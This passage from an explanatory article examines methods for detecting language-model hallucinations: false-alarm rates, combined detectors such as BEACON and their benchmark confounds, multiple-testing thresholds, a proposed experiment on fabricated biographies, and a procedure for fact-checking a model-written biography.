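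As models improve, a larger share of flags will be wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts. OpenAI warns that error rates on these prompts don't represent ordinary use. But if a similar improvement cut the share of false claims from 5% to 2%, only 7.5% of flags would be correct.

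The detector in the first example could still save work. Someone who looked up the 230 flagged claims, less than a quarter of the total, would find 80% of the errors, and only 1.3% of the unflagged claims would be false. Deleting every flagged claim would be a bad idea, since it would remove 190 true claims to get rid of 40 false ones.

### Do several signals work better than one?

Combining detectors might reduce both kinds of mistake. In *BEACON*, Bera, Ali and colleagues (2026) calculated 31 measurements for each question and trained a classifier to combine them. The measurements included semantic entropy, the similarity of the sampled answers, and whether the answer changed when the model reasoned step by step or the question was reworded. The measurements required about 29 generations per question.

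The classifier had an AUROC of 0.825 in its best run, and the main version averaged 0.812 over five runs. Semantic entropy alone scored 0.595, and a SelfCheckGPT-style comparison of samples scored 0.579. A version that uses less compute, with four measurements and five generations, reached 0.780.

The benchmark consisted of Mistral 7B's 7,617 answers to questions from seven existing datasets. The datasets covered common misconceptions, trivia, little-known people and things, Google searches, questions that need several steps, yes-or-no questions, and questions that the accompanying passage doesn't answer. A program marked an answer correct if its numerical representation was similar enough to that of a reference answer, so it may have marked some wrong fillers correct.

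The seven sets also differed greatly in difficulty. Mistral got 27% of the yes-or-no questions wrong and 85% of those that need several steps. A classifier could therefore score well just by recognising which set a question came from. The paper's figures for each set imply that a detector that gave every answer its set's error rate, without looking at the answer, would have an AUROC of about 0.78. (This is approximate, because the listed sizes of the sets add up to 6,017 instead of 7,617.)

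Bera and colleagues rescaled the measurements within each set, which makes the sets harder to tell apart. But when they trained and tested the classifier on one set at a time, its AUROC was only 0.54 to 0.75. Less training data may explain part of the drop. The untrained methods could not learn how difficult each set was, so comparing them with the classifier's combined score is unfair. Error rates in Cherif's own tests differed 37-fold between subject areas, so any score that pools several subjects could have the same problem.

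Cluster entropy, one of the 31 measurements, is another measure of how widely the answers spread. Alone, it had an AUROC of 0.281, but reversing it would give 0.719, well above the 0.595 for semantic entropy. Researchers need labelled answers to know that they should reverse it, but the combined classifier used labelled answers too. Combining signals probably helps, but by much less than the headline comparison suggests.

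### Choosing a false-alarm rate

A user has to choose the score threshold that triggers a warning, because an AUROC doesn't set one. In the example with 5% of claims false, a user who wants to catch 80% of false claims and have half of the warnings be correct can accept false alarms on only 4.2% of true claims. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) describes a way to set the threshold from a chosen false-alarm rate.

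The method starts with a calibration set, a collection of questions that the model is known to answer correctly. For each new question, a program counts how many calibration questions have a score at least as suspicious and calculates

p = (1 + number at least as suspicious) / (1 + size of the calibration set)

If 19 of 999 calibration questions score at least as high as the new one, p is 20/1,000, or 0.02. The program flags any answer with a p of 0.10 or less, to give false alarms on at most 10% of correct answers. This works if the new questions resemble those in the calibration set.

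With several detectors, flagging an answer whenever any one of them has a p of 0.10 or less would cause too many false alarms. Four independent detectors would wrongly flag 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, of correct answers. Li and colleagues instead put the K values of p in order, from smallest to largest, and compare the one in position j with

α × j / (K × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K))

where α is the chosen false-alarm rate. For four detectors and a rate of 10%, the limits are 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048. The program flags the answer if any p is within its limit. Suppose the four values are 0.020, 0.022, 0.20 and 0.50. The smallest is above 0.012, but the second is below 0.024, so two fairly suspicious scores together cause a warning that the smallest alone would not. The full method makes the limits slightly stricter to allow for a calibration set of limited size.

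At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the combination caught 82% to 91% of errors on TriviaQA, depending on the model, and 57% to 71% on CoQA. Semantic entropy alone caught 76% to 87% on TriviaQA and 51% to 57% on CoQA. A measure of shared wording was the best single detector for two models on CoQA but the worst for all four on TriviaQA, so combining detectors helped mainly by reducing the risk of relying on one that works poorly on a given dataset.

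These detection rates may overstate how well the detectors would work in ordinary use. The researchers labeled answers with ROUGE-L and counted a question as correctly answered only if at least 18 of 20 samples passed. A question that the model got right half the time counted as an error, which makes detectors based on disagreement look better. Their calibration set of 1,000 questions was too small for the full mathematical guarantee, so they adjusted the limits to reach 10% in practice.

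Even a perfect guarantee would cover only false alarms, so stable fabrications could still get through.

### An experiment on regularity

The confounds described above suggest how to run the missing test of whether fabrications are more regular than matched true accounts.

Researchers could choose several hundred real but little-known scientists and group them by country, field and decade. A model would write a biography of about 150 words for each, covering the same six slots, without being asked to make anything up. Fact-checkers would then compare every claim with reliable sources, without seeing the detectors' scores. To study form, the researchers would pair mostly true biographies with mostly false ones of similar length from the same group. To study fillers, they would pair a false birthplace with a true one, and a false university with a true one.

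Form and fillers need separate scores. The script score would measure how closely the order of slots in one biography matches the order in other people's biographies. The filler score would be the share of other people in the group for whom the model gives the same filler. With the probabilities used earlier for Falkbjerg's birthplace, the average filler score is 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.42. If the model gives Copenhagen 90% of the time and Aarhus 10%, the average is 0.82. The researchers would compare this average with the average for true birthplaces.

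The researchers would also generate ten more answers about each false claim and call the fabrication stable if at least eight had the same false content. These answers should be separate from any that a detector uses, or the two measurements would agree automatically. The researchers should then report results for stable and varying fabrications separately. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) argues that different detectors suit different kinds of error, and an average can hide this. In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's tests, a detector based on variation among ten samples had an AUROC of 0.27 on common misconceptions, because the model's activity varied less for popular myths than for true answers.

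A second part of the experiment would use small models trained on invented people, like those of Zucchet and colleagues. The researchers would know exactly which people a model had seen, so they could recognise a lucky guess. They could also set the strength of each default, for instance by having 30%, 60% or 95% of the Danish chemists in the training data come from Copenhagen. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) similarly varied the strength of a misleading correlation in the training data, and most of the detectors it tested lost much of their precision as the correlation became stronger.

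| Measurement | Result that would support the script account | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Form of true and false biographies | About equally regular | False ones lose the usual form |
| False birthplaces when "Danish" becomes "Norwegian" | Change to Norwegian cities | Stay tied to the name, or follow no pattern |
| Where stable fabrications occur | Mostly in slots with one dominant filler | Equally often in all slots |
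| Effect of a stronger default in training | More stable fabrications about unseen people | No change |

The script account could pass all four tests even if regularity were useless for detection. If true and false biographies have much the same form, the script score will have an AUROC near 0.5. The filler score could do better if the model overuses its defaults. It would be valuable if it had an AUROC of 0.75 for stable fabrications, which repeated sampling misses, and length alone were close to 0.5.

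The groups would have to be fairly large. With 200 true and 200 false claims, an AUROC of 0.60 would have a margin of error of about ±0.055, or more if many of the claims came from the same biographies.

### Checking a biography

Until someone does this experiment, a reader can check a narrative with methods that already have some evidence behind them:

1. List the fillers as separate claims, including the unstated claim that the person exists.
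2. Ask the model about each one in new conversations and new words, without showing it the narrative, and tell it that it may answer "I don't know".
3. Compare the meaning of the answers. Treat a claim as unsupported if they vary or if the model often admits that it doesn't know.
4. Look up the claims that stay the same in a source that doesn't depend on the model.

Suppose a model writes: "Inger Falkbjerg, born in Copenhagen on 14 March 1951, is a Danish chemist. She took her doctorate at the University of Copenhagen in 1979 and joined Aarhus University in 1983." The questions should give away as little as possible. "Where did Inger Falkbjerg study?" is better than "When did she finish at the University of Copenhagen?", which supplies one of the fillers. Five rewordings of each question might produce these answers, which are made up for this example:

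| Claim | New answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Born on 14 March 1951 | 2 June 1948; 30 September 1953; 8 May 1951; don't know (twice) | Varies |
| Born in Copenhagen | Copenhagen (five times) | Stable |
| Doctorate from the University of Copenhagen | Copenhagen (four times); Aarhus | Mostly stable |
| Doctorate in 1979 | 1976; 1978; 1979; 1980; don't know | Varies |
| Joined Aarhus University in 1983 | 1979; 1981; 1986; never worked there; don't know | Varies |

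The birthday and the other two dates should be removed unless a source confirms them. The birthplace and the university still need checking, even though the model has repeated them. If a claim passes when at least four of five answers agree with it, a false default that the model gives 60% of the time will pass about 34% of the time. One that it gives 95% of the time will pass about 98% of the time, the same rate as a true fact that it gives equally often.

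A long text may have too many stable claims to look up, and most of them will usually be true. It makes sense to start with the claims that would do the most harm if wrong, and with numbers and dates, which Qiu and colleagues found language models got wrong particularly often. They also found that search results helped five Qwen3 models find and correct planted mistakes, generally more than written reasoning did. However, weak models with search could still do worse than strong ones without it.

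The best claim to check first is that Falkbjerg exists. A doctorate should leave a thesis in a library catalogue, and a university job should leave publications or staff records. A search finds none of these, which is stronger evidence than a missing web page, since a real chemist who retired years ago might not have one. The whole biography should therefore be removed, including Copenhagen, which the model gave every time.
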